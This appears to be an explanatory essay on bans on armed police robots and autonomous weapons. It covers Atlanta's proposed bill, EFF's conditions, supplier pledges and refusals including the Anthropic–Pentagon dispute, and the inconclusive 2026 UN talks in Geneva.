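Liliana Bakhtiari, a member of Atlanta's city council, introduced a bill that would stop the city from buying AI weapons or accepting them, including as gifts from companies or federal agencies. The city was not considering any at the time, according to *As AI in policing grows more powerful, Atlanta leaders debate* (Doudna, 2026). In late September 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an "Autonomous Warfare Command" to speed up the military's use of robots and AI, and Bakhtiari expects such technology to reach local police.

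In June 2026, EFF set out conditions for an effective ban. The ban should cover both drones and ground robots, so that police can't avoid it by switching from one to the other. It should forbid all bodily harm, including harm from pepper spray, rubber bullets and Tasers, which San Francisco's rule on deadly force does not cover. EFF also says governments should not buy armed machines. Isaacs and colleagues take a milder approach and would extend the laws on officers' conduct to the robots that officers use.

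The ban on buying is probably the most useful of EFF's conditions. Once a department owns an armed drone, only a written rule prevents its use, and such rules can change quickly. New Orleans changed its drone manual twice within weeks. A department that owns none has to find the money, place an order and train its pilots, which gives opponents months to notice. But under a total ban, police facing another gunman like the one in Dallas would have to send in officers or wait.

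### When suppliers refuse

Companies can also refuse to arm their robots. Boston Dynamics, the maker of the New York robot dog, signed an open letter pledging not to weaponise its robots. It has also backed a Massachusetts bill to ban armed robots, which robotics experts supported at a hearing in July 2025 (Wessling, 2025, *Experts support Massachusetts bill to ban weaponized robots*). A manufacturer may support a ban partly because armed robots frighten its other customers, but a law, unlike a pledge, would also bind its competitors.

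Voluntary limits have a poor record elsewhere in the industry. Skydio has backed away from its earlier position on weapons, and in 2026 an Axon executive was again discussing the kind of Taser drone the company had put on hold.

A larger dispute came in early 2026, when the Pentagon wanted to use the AI company Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic's contract barred the US government from using them for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. When Anthropic refused to drop these terms, the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk", a term the government had previously reserved for foreign adversaries, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology. Anthropic signalled that it would go to court. Hours later, OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon, according to Sinha's (2026) opinion column *When AI goes to war*.

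Refusal by AI suppliers is probably a weaker check on a government than refusal by soldiers, because suppliers can be replaced faster. A government would struggle to replace a thousand soldiers in an afternoon, but it can change its AI supplier by signing another contract, and it can punish the company that refused to deter others from doing the same.

The refusal may still have had some effect. Sinha describes OpenAI's limits as similar to Anthropic's on paper. OpenAI also kept control of its safety software and agreed to supply its models only through the cloud. A company that runs the model on its own computers can cut off a customer who breaks the terms, as SpaceX could with its satellite service. A weapon that has to work without a connection can't use a cloud-only model. It is unclear whether OpenAI would cut off the Pentagon after seeing what happened to Anthropic.

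### The talks at the United Nations

Governments could agree by treaty to give up autonomous weapons, so that none had to do so alone. They have discussed this at the UN for years, and the secretary-general, António Guterres, asked them to begin negotiating binding rules by the end of 2026. Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries proposed starting those negotiations before a week of talks in Geneva that November.

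The talks ended on 21 November without a commitment to binding rules. Countries agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to the Associated Press report *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026). Activists accused military powers such as Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. They said most countries supported work towards a treaty. However, the talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where any member can block an agreement because decisions require consensus.

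Even a strong accord would not protect demonstrators from such machines unless the countries widened the convention's scope. The convention covers armed conflict and excludes riots and similar internal disturbances, so a government could use an autonomous weapon on a crowd in its own capital without breaking the accord.
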